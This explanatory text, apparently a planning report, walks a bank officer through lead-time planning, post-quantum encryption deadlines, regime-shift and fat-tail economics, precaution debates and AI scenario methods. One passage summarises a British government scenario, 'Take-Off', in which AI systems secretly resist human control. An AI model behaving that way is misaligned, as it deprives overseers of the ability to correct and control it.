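A measure protects the bank only once it is working, so the officer should consider the chance of a jump during its lead time. The table gives this chance for four measures, using illustrative lead times and two hazard rates close to her team's estimates.

| Measure | Lead time | Chance of a jump before it is ready, at 0.2 a year | At 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
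| Practise restoring systems from backup | 6 weeks | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hire and train more staff to handle attacks | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% |
| Replace the login and fraud systems | 18 months | 26% | 1.5% |
| Rebuild the payments system with a manual fallback | 4 years | 55% | 4% |

The two halves of her team disagree about every percentage, but the measures come in the same order at either rate. The planning rule is to start the slow measures first, before any warning, because a warning would probably come too late for them. If money is short, she can delay the quick measures until the danger looks closer.

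The rule needs an exception when the same people must do both projects and can handle only one at a time. At a rate of 0.2, doing the six weeks of backup practice first raises from 26 to 28 percent the chance that the jump comes before the new login system is ready. Replacing the login system first raises from 2 to 28 percent the chance that the jump comes before the backup practice is finished. In that case it makes sense to do the quick project first. If different people can do the two projects, both should start now.

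A measure with a long lead time still has to be worth its cost. If the $40 million systems last ten years, owning them costs the bank about $6 million a year, made up of $4 million of the purchase price and $2 million in lost interest at 5 percent. If they would prevent the whole loss from a jump, they are worth buying at a yearly chance of 1 percent, when the average loss is $10 million a year, but not at 0.1 percent, when it is $1 million. The bank can't wait for the first sign of a jump, because the systems have a lead time of eighteen months. If it could install them within a week, it might be able to wait and save the $6 million a year in the meantime.

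She may also be able to shorten the lead time by doing some of the work early. If the design and the choice of supplier would cost $3 million and take six of the eighteen months, she could do them now and postpone the rest. If she later decided to go ahead, the chance of a jump before the systems were ready would be 18 percent instead of 26. That may be worth the money when her team can't agree whether the full purchase is worthwhile, although the design will go out of date.

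### Encryption and the quantum computer

Governments have been applying the lead-time rule to encryption. Much of the world's communication relies on public-key encryption, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key. One common method, RSA, is secure because ordinary computers can't factor very large numbers in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once one exists.

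The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this problem. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before the machines arrive, and earlier still where data has to stay confidential for a long time. In his inequality, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration to new encryption will take, and z is the number of years until the machine exists. There is a problem if:

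x + y > z

The bank might need to keep its loan files secret for ten years and take five years to migrate. A file sent on the last day before the migration ends must then stay secret until fifteen years from now. If the machine arrives in twelve years, files sent in the first two years are safe, but those sent in the next three will still be sensitive when someone can read them. If the machine arrives in eight years, some of the files the bank sends this afternoon will become readable while they are still sensitive, and even an instant migration could protect only files sent later.

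Nobody knows z, so the officer can treat it as a random wait. If the hazard is constant and the expected wait is fifteen years, there is a 63 percent chance that the machine arrives within the fifteen years the bank needs. A constant hazard overstates the danger in the next year or two, since engineers can't build a huge quantum computer overnight, and understates it later if they make steady progress.

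Recent estimates suggest that the machine could be smaller than people thought. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces estimates of how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, it would take to break 2,048-bit RSA. In 2019 the estimate was about 20 million. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google cut it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025). He saw no way to reduce it a further tenfold without changing his assumptions about the hardware.

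Other researchers then changed those assumptions. A design called Pinnacle would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, and one that uses atoms as qubits might need as few as 10,000. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimated about 23,000 qubits and just over three days of computing, assuming a type of qubit that is free of one of the two main kinds of error.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a design with fewer qubits can be harder to build. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that Pinnacle would take almost a month to break a key and would need each qubit to connect to ten others. They think a larger machine with simpler connections is better understood and probably more feasible. But even among estimates with comparable hardware assumptions, the number of qubits required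 has fallen sharply over the past decade. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than half a million qubits could break the elliptic-curve keys behind most cryptocurrencies within minutes, almost twenty times fewer than earlier work suggested.

Hardware results so far are much less alarming. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) reports tests in which a public IBM machine factored only very small numbers, such as 15 and 21. Much smaller machines had factored these more than twenty years earlier. The paper concludes that a machine with a million qubits needs another ten to fifteen years of work, and that fears of a near-term threat are premature. Companies can be more optimistic about their own products. Microsoft, for example, expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum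 encryption be implemented years earlier?*

Even under the sceptical estimate, the bank has a problem because its loan files need fifteen years of protection. The size of machine needed has been shrinking, so two decades of factoring 15 and 21 don't show that the hazard is low today. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He still supported a draft US plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after that year and ban it after 2035, because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

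The American government has since moved its deadlines earlier. In 2022 it aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires federal agencies to protect how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030, and to replace those systems' digital signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a proposed rule that would make contractors meet the new standards by the end of 2030. According to Techzine, the European Union's roadmap also sets 2030 as the deadline for critical infrastructure.

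Mosca's inequality supports the decision to protect keys before signatures. An adversary can record a key exchange now and break it later, but forging a signature usually requires a machine that already works, so for most signatures x is close to zero. If the expected wait is fifteen years, there is about a 31 percent chance that a machine arrives before agencies have to replace their signatures, and about a 62 percent chance that one arrives in time to expose a ten-year secret sent just before the 2030 deadline. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, citing adversaries who are already collecting data.

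The schedule shows why the migration takes so long. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* describes the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, which have them spend 2026 and 2027 planning and listing the systems that use vulnerable encryption. Agencies then run pilots and move key exchange on priority systems through 2030, signatures in 2031 and everything else by 2035. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST published guidance in October 2026 on which systems to move first. A bank could make its own inventory now at little cost, because it needs the list whatever year the machine arrives.

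Moving early is also risky because the new encryption may fail. According to Techzine, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. The budget office therefore also wants agencies to plan for "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one method for another without rebuilding the system. This shortens the lead time of the next migration, whether it is needed because of a quantum computer or a new mathematical attack.

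### Whether to hold back in the meantime

The lead-time rule covers when to start preparing, but not whether the bank should hold back until the jump comes, for example by freezing its AI projects. Economists have studied a similar choice in fisheries, where a "regime shift" can suddenly kill the fish or slow their growth. They use optimal-control models to find the best course of action over time instead of a single best decision.

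Without any threat, the owner of a fishery can sell a tonne of fish and earn interest on the money, or leave the fish in the sea to breed. The stock is best when the last tonne left in the sea adds fish at the same rate as money earns interest. In a standard example where fish multiply quickly at first and more slowly as the sea fills up, the best stock at 5 percent interest is 47.5 percent of what the sea can hold.

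In 1988, William Reed added the possibility of a sudden collapse. Polasky and colleagues explain that this gives the owner a reason to catch more fish now, because fish left in the sea may die before anyone can sell them. But if a larger stock makes a collapse less likely, the owner also has a reason to catch fewer. Reed found that the threat could make the best policy either more cautious or more aggressive.

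Polasky and colleagues separated the situations that earlier work had tended to run together. Their results, which a journal published in 2011, depend on whether the owner can influence the hazard and on what the shift does to the fish:

| | The shift destroys the stock | The shift slows its growth |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can't influence the hazard | Catch more now | No change before the shift |
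| A larger stock lowers the hazard | Could go either way | Catch less now |

If the owner can't influence the hazard and the shift would kill all the fish, the hazard rate is added to the interest rate. At 5 percent interest and a hazard rate of 0.2, each tonne left in the sea has to earn 25 percent a year to be worth the risk. In the example, the owner reduces the stock from 47.5 to 37.5 percent of the sea's capacity.

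The same arithmetic applies to the bank. Software that saves $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million at 5 percent interest, but only $4 million if a jump would make it worthless and the hazard rate is 0.2. The officer should therefore prefer short contracts for such software and use it fully while it works. She should also apply this discount to the $40 million systems if the jump might defeat them too.

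If the shift only slows the growth of the fish, and the owner can't influence the hazard, the best stock before the shift is still 47.5 percent. Each fish left in the sea will fetch the same price after the shift as before it, so the threat does not change the value of keeping one more. The owner will want a smaller stock afterwards and can sell the surplus then. Fishing less in advance would only reduce profit. The bank's office building is a similar asset if it would sell for the same price after a jump in AI. The two posts the officer left empty may be similar too, if new hires would be equally useful before and after the jump.

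The result changes when the owner's choices affect the chance of a shift. If a larger stock makes the shift less likely, and the shift would slow the stock's growth without killing the fish, the owner should always catch less. The bank's closest equivalent is its payments desk. Each trained person who leaves makes the bank less likely to recover from a failure, so it should keep more trained staff there than daily work requires.

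Climate policy poses the same kind of problem on a much larger scale, since emissions raise the chance of passing a tipping point. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) estimated the damage from one more ton of carbon in 2005 at $61 when they included only economic risks, and at $125 when they added climate tipping points. They found that even tipping events short of catastrophe could produce a high estimate.

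A bank that freezes its AI projects does not delay any laboratory's next model, so it does not make a jump less likely. The freeze might still be sensible if it reduced the damage a jump could do to the bank. Governments and AI laboratories can change the hazard for everyone, so the case for restraint is much stronger for them than for one bank.

These conclusions depend on Polasky and colleagues' simplifying assumptions that income rises in direct proportion to the catch, that the shift happens only once, and that the owner never learns more about the hazard. To reports that later researchers dropped the first assumption and found that the best response could become more aggressive, even where the original model always recommended caution. This happened if the planner did not much mind large swings in the catch from year to year.

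The fishery models in the table also leave out preparation, since the owner decides only how much to catch. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2011) compares mitigation, which lowers the chance of a shift, with adaptation, which limits the damage, and derives a test of whether to start adapting at once, wait or not adapt at all. A bank can do almost nothing to lower the chance of a jump in AI, but it can adapt by practising how to restore its systems, and it can keep launching products while it does so.

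## Does a small chance of an extreme outcome justify any cost?

The officer's calculations have assumed that a jump would cost the bank $1 billion, but she is as uncertain about the size of the loss as about its date. If the distribution of possible losses has a fat enough tail, a few extreme possibilities can raise the average loss so much that almost any precaution seems worth its cost.

### Why the average is hard to estimate

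The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss, m, and a tail index, a, which determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The chance that a loss exceeds x is:

(m/x)ᵃ

A lower index means a fatter tail. If a is above 1, the average loss is a/(a − 1) times the minimum loss. If a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, so the average of the bank's recorded losses never converges, however many it records.

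Suppose the bank records every cyber loss of at least $1 million. The table compares two possible tails.

| | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.6 million | $1.9 million |
| Loss exceeded one time in ten | $4.6 million | $8.1 million |
| Loss exceeded one time in 1,000 | $100 million | $534 million |
| Average loss | $3 million | $11 million |

A few years of records would look much the same whether the tail index was 1.5 or 1.1, but the average loss is almost four times as large at 1.1. At 1.5, half of the average comes from losses above $4 million, and one loss in eight is that large. At 1.1, half comes from losses above about $1 billion, which make up one loss in 2,000. A bank that records two losses a year would wait about a thousand years, on average, to see one that large.

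Statistical methods don't solve this problem. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses. If the officer has 20 losses and estimates an index of 1.3, the plausible range is about 0.7 to 1.9. The average loss could then be anything from about twice the minimum loss to infinity.

Much larger data sets have the same weakness. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail index of 4.2 from all falls of at least 15 percent, but only 2.4 (standard error 0.75) from falls of more than 70 percent, which matter most for the average.

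The bank's owners can't lose more than the capital they have put in. If that is $2 billion, their average loss per incident is just under $3 million at an index of 1.5 and $6.3 million at 1.1. Even at an index of 1, it is only $8.6 million. Depositors, customers or the state bear any loss beyond the capital, so a supervisor should worry more than the owners about a fatter tail.

With two incidents a year, a measure that prevented a third of the owners' losses would save them about $2 million a year under the thinner tail and $4.2 million under the fatter one. If it costs $1.5 million a year, the officer should buy it, because it saves more than that under either tail. If it costs $3 million, it is worth buying only under the fatter tail, and she can't determine from her records which tail is right. Expected loss is therefore enough to decide some purchases but not the total budget.

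### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Humanity has no equivalent of the owners' limited liability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should pay today to protect themselves against a possible loss with no clear limit. His answer, which he called the dismal theorem, rests on several premises.

He starts by assuming that consumption about two centuries from now follows some distribution, such as a bell curve, but that nobody knows how wide it is. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of past observations.

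Uncertainty about the bell curve's width makes its tail fatter. Allowing for every width consistent with the data gives a different curve, known as Student's t. With ten observations, the chance of a result six standard deviations below the middle rises from about 1 in a billion to about 1 in 15,000. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number turns it back into a bell curve. The data contain too few extreme events to show how often they occur.

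Weitzman also assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable to people as they get poorer, with no upper limit on its value. Economists call the number that measures how fast this value rises relative risk aversion. If it is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people when their consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1 percent of today's level.

Finally, Weitzman assumes that nothing stops consumption from approaching zero. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar then rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. When he averages over all outcomes, he finds that people should give up an infinite amount today for one guaranteed extra dollar in the future.

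He does not take the infinity literally. To get a finite answer, he puts a floor under consumption, and sets it by asking how much a society would pay for a small reduction in the chance of its own end. Economists ask a similar question about individuals to estimate the value of a statistical life. Let V be the value of avoiding the end, measured in multiples of present consumption, and q its probability. At a risk aversion of 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is:

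qV/(1 + qV)

In Weitzman's example, V is 1,000 and q is 0.5 percent, so people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption. If V were 100, roughly his figure for one person's life, the answer would be 33 percent. The floor makes the answer finite but not much more useful for setting a budget, because nobody has a reliable way to value a civilisation.

Weitzman concluded that anyone who leaves the extreme tail out of a climate analysis should have to justify doing so. But he asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admitted he did not know the full answer. He wanted analysts to decide case by case how far the principle applied. If a danger threatens only a small part of someone's assets, he wrote, the fatness of the tail matters much less. By that test, the theorem gives the officer no reason to spend without limit on the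 bank's defences, since the owners' loss is limited.

### When the theorem fails

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem's conditions were too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the argument in his 2010 draft, attacking the premise that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption. On Weitzman's premise, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny chances of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

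Nordhaus also argued that possible warming might have an upper limit. Weitzman had roughly combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5 percent. Nordhaus objected to the way he combined them, and used 400,000 years of ice-core data to estimate an upper limit of about 12°C. A firm limit of that kind would rule out the infinite result.

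In his reply to the first version of the critique, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), Weitzman wrote that he would find the figures disturbing even if the 5 percent should have been 2 percent. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model, so if it gives unreasonable results in extreme cases, that model's results are in doubt too. Weitzman's position on the temperature limit is stronger, because a limit on warming does not set a limit on the damage. Economists have hardly any evidence about what 12°C of warming would do to people's lives.

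Nordhaus points out that a fat tail produces the infinite result only if it is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. From his data on national disasters, he took a tail index of 3 as typical and calculated that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he thought was higher than economists normally observe. However, he appears to have used the tail index in a formula that requires the tail index minus one, and correcting this lowers the threshold to 3. According to *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), research in finance and macroeconomics puts risk aversion between 2 and 5 or even higher, so the history of economic disasters is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests.

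Even an infinite expected loss would not show that a particular measure is worth buying. Nordhaus observes that Weitzman's theorem includes no policies. If no available policy could stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. For the same reason, the officer should credit the new login systems only with the losses they would prevent, which exclude losses from any attack that bypasses the login.

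Nordhaus also describes a check that the officer can use without knowing the tail index. Suppose a town plans for the worst earthquake it expects in a century and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for earthquakes that are ten times rarer, a hundred times rarer and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the extreme tail makes little difference to the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best distance, and the town has to set a limit on other grounds. The officer can do the same with rarer and larger attacks. If including those attacks doesn't change which measures she would buy, her team can stop arguing about them.

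### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defended a strict rule without relying on a utility function. They distinguished harm that stays local from ruin, a loss that nobody can recover from. Someone who takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of death every day for ten years has a 97 percent chance of dying, even though each day's risk looked acceptable.

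Taleb and his co-authors concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to actions that might cause ruin on a global scale, because no benefit can make up for it. They argued that people who propose such an action should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They restricted this rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. They thought the rule justified severe limits on genetically modified crops, but they considered the harm from nuclear power more contained and better understood.

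The point about repetition is sound. A board that approves a 0.5 percent chance of failure one year at a time may never notice that the risk adds up to 14 percent over thirty years.

But repeated risk makes ruin certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the chance starts at 1 percent and halves each year as people learn, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2 percent. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also raises the same problem as Nordhaus's asteroid example, because any possibility of ruin, however remote, would then justify any expense.

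Applying the rule also requires deciding which actions could cause ruin, and careful people disagree about that. Five years earlier, Weitzman had considered the same crops and judged them far less likely than climate change to cause an environmental disaster. He reasoned that countless genetic combinations have already competed in nature, so plants modified for human purposes are unlikely to displace the wild ones that survived. Taleb and his co-authors would put the burden of proof on the crops' developers, but that doesn't establish whether the crops are dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

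### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong precautionary principle calls for regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is weak and regulation is expensive. Sunstein argued that this principle is paralysing, because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create risks. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from side effects, but some die while they wait. Restricting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, often vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook others.

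The officer would face this problem if she considered banning AI tools across the bank. Staff could leak customer data through them or trust a wrong answer, so a strong principle would support the ban. But the ban would also stop the security team from using AI to find flaws before criminals do, so the same principle would forbid the ban.

Sunstein still proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under it, decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should also consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates dangers of its own. When they can estimate the probabilities, they should use them, though they may pay extra for a margin of safety against catastrophe.

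This removes much of the paralysis, because most choices don't involve a catastrophe on either side. For example, the officer could prohibit an AI agent from moving money without human approval, since the prohibition would at worst slow payments. Taleb and his co-authors similarly avoid much of the paralysis by confining their rule to global ruin. The objection still holds when both options could end in catastrophe, as with a technology that might cause one global disaster and be needed to prevent another. Decision-makers then have to make the estimate they hoped to avoid, of which disaster is worse or more likely.

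### Several catastrophes at once

Even if each precaution is justified on its own, a society might still be wrong to pay for all of them. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption unless people prevent it. Preventing one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and in the future. The example assumes a risk aversion of 2.

If both catastrophes are coming, people should be willing to pay up to 40 percent of what they have to prevent one of them, so preventing one for 35 percent is worthwhile. After that, their future is less desperate and they have less money, so preventing the second is worth only 33 percent of what remains but still costs 35 percent. They do best to prevent one and accept the other. Preventing both is still better than preventing neither, so an analyst who compared only those two options would recommend spending too much.

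The rule that Martin and Pindyck derive for choosing among any number of catastrophes is that benefits add but costs multiply. They express the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that people would give up to prevent it, and the cost as the share they would actually have to give up. They then convert each share, s, into units of welfare. If risk aversion is r, the conversion is:

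1/(1 − s)ʳ⁻¹ − 1

When r is 2, this simplifies to s/(1 − s). Writing B for a converted benefit and K for a converted cost, people should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. One of Martin and Pindyck's examples has three catastrophes, and risk aversion is again 2. Preventing the large one is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Preventing each of the two smaller ones is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25. The possible choices score as follows.

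| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| The large one | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| The large one and one small | 2.6 / (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| Both small | 2.2 / (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 / (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |

The best choice is to prevent the two smaller catastrophes and leave the large one. A planner who dealt with the worst threat first would miss this answer, because she would prevent the large catastrophe, then one of the small ones, and stop there since preventing the other as well would lower the score. In general, planners have to compare the combinations, although Martin and Pindyck prove that they can rule out any precaution that costs more than it is worth on its own.

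The usual rule of funding every project worth more than it costs works if the projects are few and small relative to the economy, or if risk aversion is exactly 1. It can fail when there are many projects, even if each is small. Suppose there are very many catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, people should prevent only 17 of them, and at 4, only 6. In the 2014 working paper *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck point out that preventing all of them would reduce consumption almost to zero.

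The 2015 article applies the rule to seven real threats, using rough estimates of each one's likelihood, damage and cost of prevention. Taken separately, every threat is worth preventing. At a risk aversion of 2, however, society should prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is the rarest of the seven but very damaging, so preventing it matters more to people who dislike extreme losses. Martin and Pindyck describe their figures as speculative and largely illustrative, so the exercise is more useful for showing that the choice is sensitive to risk aversion than for deciding which threats governments should ignore.

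Their method also applies to a single measure that prevents several catastrophes. If one project costing a fifth of consumption prevented both of the smaller catastrophes in the example, the benefits would still add up but people would pay the cost only once, so the score would rise from 1.41 to 1.76.

### Setting limits on the bank's budget

The officer can start by separating losses that would end the bank from those it would survive. With $2 billion of capital, the bank would survive a $1 billion loss, terrible as it would be, so she can compare the average cost of such a loss with the cost of preventing it. For losses large enough to end the bank, she should look for ways one event could use up all the capital, and prevent them where she can. For example, if an attacker could destroy the live records and the backups together, the bank could cheaply prevent this by keeping one copy offline.

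There is a limit to what the bank should pay, even to avoid ruin. If protecting a business line costs more than the line is worth, the bank can shrink or close it. If the whole bank failed, its owners would lose their $2 billion but no more, so a 0.1 percent yearly chance of failure costs them $2 million a year on average. They might reasonably pay a few times that to avoid the risk, but not most of the bank's profits.

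She also needs to cap total spending on precaution before her staff propose individual measures, because approving each proposal separately puts no limit on the total. Suppose the bank earns $200 million a year and the board sets the cap at $10 million. The board has to choose that number by considering how much profit it would give up in years when nothing happens, because none of the economists' formulas produces it. The board should revisit the cap when the evidence changes.

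Within the cap, she should compare combinations of measures, because several may protect against the same loss. At a 1 percent yearly chance of a jump, login systems that prevented the whole loss would save an average of $10 million a year and cost $6 million, for a net gain of $4 million. If practising how to restore systems cost $1 million a year and halved the loss from a jump, it would save $5 million, so its net gain would also be $4 million.

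Each measure is worth buying on its own, and the bank could afford both. But together they would cost $7 million and still save only $10 million, for a net gain of $3 million. Once the bank has the restoration practice, adding the login systems would cost $6 million a year and save only $5 million more. The practice would also help with failures unrelated to AI, so the bank should fund it first. It should then buy the login systems only if they would prevent enough of the remaining losses, including any that could put the bank out of business.

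## How are scenarios built that include a sudden jump?

The officer can compare measures only against events her team has imagined. If nobody has described an attack that defeats the login system and keeps the bank from restoring its payments, the budget will include nothing for it. Scenarios provide such descriptions, but the usual ways of writing them tend to leave out sudden jumps.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the tests analysts apply to a scenario. It has to be possible (though not necessarily likely), internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it has to challenge what the organisation expects. A workshop usually produces three to five scenarios, which should also differ from one another in structure, not just in degree.

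### Two axes and four futures

In the two-axis method, a team starts with a question that has an end date, such as "What could stop a bank from making payments between now and 2031?" It lists the forces that could affect the answer and scores each for importance and uncertainty. Important but predictable forces, such as the retirement of the staff who know the old payments system, go into every scenario. The two forces that are both very important and very uncertain become the axes.

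Suppose the team varies how fast AI progresses and whether criminals can get the strongest models. Combining slow or fast progress with restricted or open access gives four futures. The team writes a story of how the world reached each one and checks how the bank's plans would perform in it.

The choice of axes leaves out the jump. "Slow" and "fast" describe how far AI has come by 2031, and most people will imagine steady progress until then. In all four stories, the bank could watch that progress, start its eighteen-month login replacement in 2028 and finish in time.

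A better axis for the bank would be how much warning it gets, measured from the first clear sign of danger to an attack that works. The scenarios at one end give it more than eighteen months, and those at the other give it less. AI can be equally capable in 2031 in both cases, but the replacement is ready in time only if the bank has more than eighteen months.

### Combining many uncertainties

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The team lists the parameters that matter, gives each a few possible values and writes out every combination. It then removes the impossible ones and develops a handful of the rest into stories.

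The bank might use three parameters:

- how much notice it gets (over eighteen months, a few months or none)
- who gets the new model first (defenders by several months, everyone at once or criminals)
- what the model defeats (the login, the payments desk or a supplier)

These give 27 combinations, or 24 after removing the three that pair no notice with a head start for defenders. Those three are contradictory because a head start of several months would itself be notice.

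Teams usually remove more than the contradictory combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the British government built an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. It took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense and those they found implausible, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Removing implausible scenarios can easily remove those with a sudden jump. For example, most physicists would have rejected a scenario with a 90-kelvin superconductor a few years before one was discovered.

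The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, removed a sudden jump even earlier in the process. Its initial list of 25 parameters included a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligence within a month. The researchers dropped it when they cut the list to nine, because they saw it as an upstream cause that mostly made AI more likely to pursue goals its developers never intended. That may be reasonable for a study of global AI policy, but for a bank or a ministry, the main effect of such a jump is to take away the time to respond.

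Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The researchers narrowed these down by judging pairs and triplets of values. This saves work, but one mistake can have a large effect, because excluding a pair removes a quarter of all the combinations. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could already speed up AI research at least threefold. A jump in hacking ability alone might start such a race, but this rule excludes that scenario.

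The officer's team can avoid this by removing only contradictions. It can also reserve one place in the final set for a scenario with a jump that comes without warning, regardless of the vote.

### Working backward from a failure

A team can also start with a failure and work out how it could have happened. British supervisors require banks to do a version of this, called reverse stress testing, in which a bank looks for the circumstances that would make its business unviable.

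The officer's team might begin the scenario on a Friday when the bank has made no payments for five days. Staff restored the system twice that week, but attackers broke in again through the same flaw, which was still open because the supplier needed nine weeks to fix it. The attackers had found the flaw within hours, using a model that had become free to download the previous weekend. These events take less than a week, and the team can check most of the scenario today by asking how long the supplier's last three repairs took and whether the bank could make urgent payments without the system.

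Treating the failure as a fact seems to help people explain it. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they had to regard it as certain than when it was only possible. More reasons are not necessarily better ones, however, and the method doesn't show how likely a failure is, since a determined team can explain how almost anything might happen.

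When a team builds a scenario backward from a failure, it leaves out the sudden jump if it attributes the failure to a familiar cause, such as a flooded data centre, or assumes that each step takes as long as it did in past incidents. To prevent this, the officer can ask the team for the shortest credible time for each step.

### How recent AI scenarios treat speed

Three organisations have recently published sets of scenarios for AI. The table compares them with *AI 2027*, a single detailed story from 2025. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is the second set, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenarios derived from the think tank's nine parameters.

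| | Purpose | Method | Speed of AI progress | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Test British government policies | Six uncertainties, combined with expert help | Slows, continues or takes off by 2030 | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Give governments a range for AI progress | Literature, interviews and extended trends | Stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030 | None |
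| Özcan and colleagues | Show policymakers where decisions matter | Nine yes-or-no parameters and expert review | A different pace in each of five futures, with sudden breaks in some | None |
| *AI 2027* | Show in detail how superintelligence might arrive | One story, extended step by step | Very fast once AI automates AI research | Separate forecasts of dates |

The British set has five scenarios. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. It accelerates dramatically in Take-Off, where AI systems outperform experts at nearly all mental work and secretly resist human control. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The scenarios leave out any response by the British government so that departments can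 test their own responses.

The bank should pay as much attention to the security scores as to the capability scores. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Open Frontier, anyone can download models almost as good as the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The bank might be worse off there than in Transformation Economy, where AI is much more capable but security also scores 4.

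The dates in the stories are less helpful, because in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off the most capable systems arrive from 2029 onwards, more than two years after publication, so a department could pass the test with a plan that needs two years of preparation. The officer could make the test harder by moving the start of Take-Off to next month.

The office also recommends that departments introduce a shock into a scenario, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. A department can use this exercise to add a jump to any of the five worlds, including the slow ones. The office warns that a slowdown could itself leave institutions more exposed to surprise by a later breakthrough. Its two other recommended exercises are backcasting, which starts from a future the department wants and works back to the steps needed to reach it, and stress testing, which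 runs a policy through all five worlds. The office also tells departments to ask how they would meet their objectives in each world, where their plans would fail, and what they could measure to tell which world was developing.

The health department adapted the set by using only the three worlds with high AI capability. This was sensible because the department wanted to know how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. But it learned little from the exercise about how suddenly that AI might arrive, and so whether there would be time to retrain staff.

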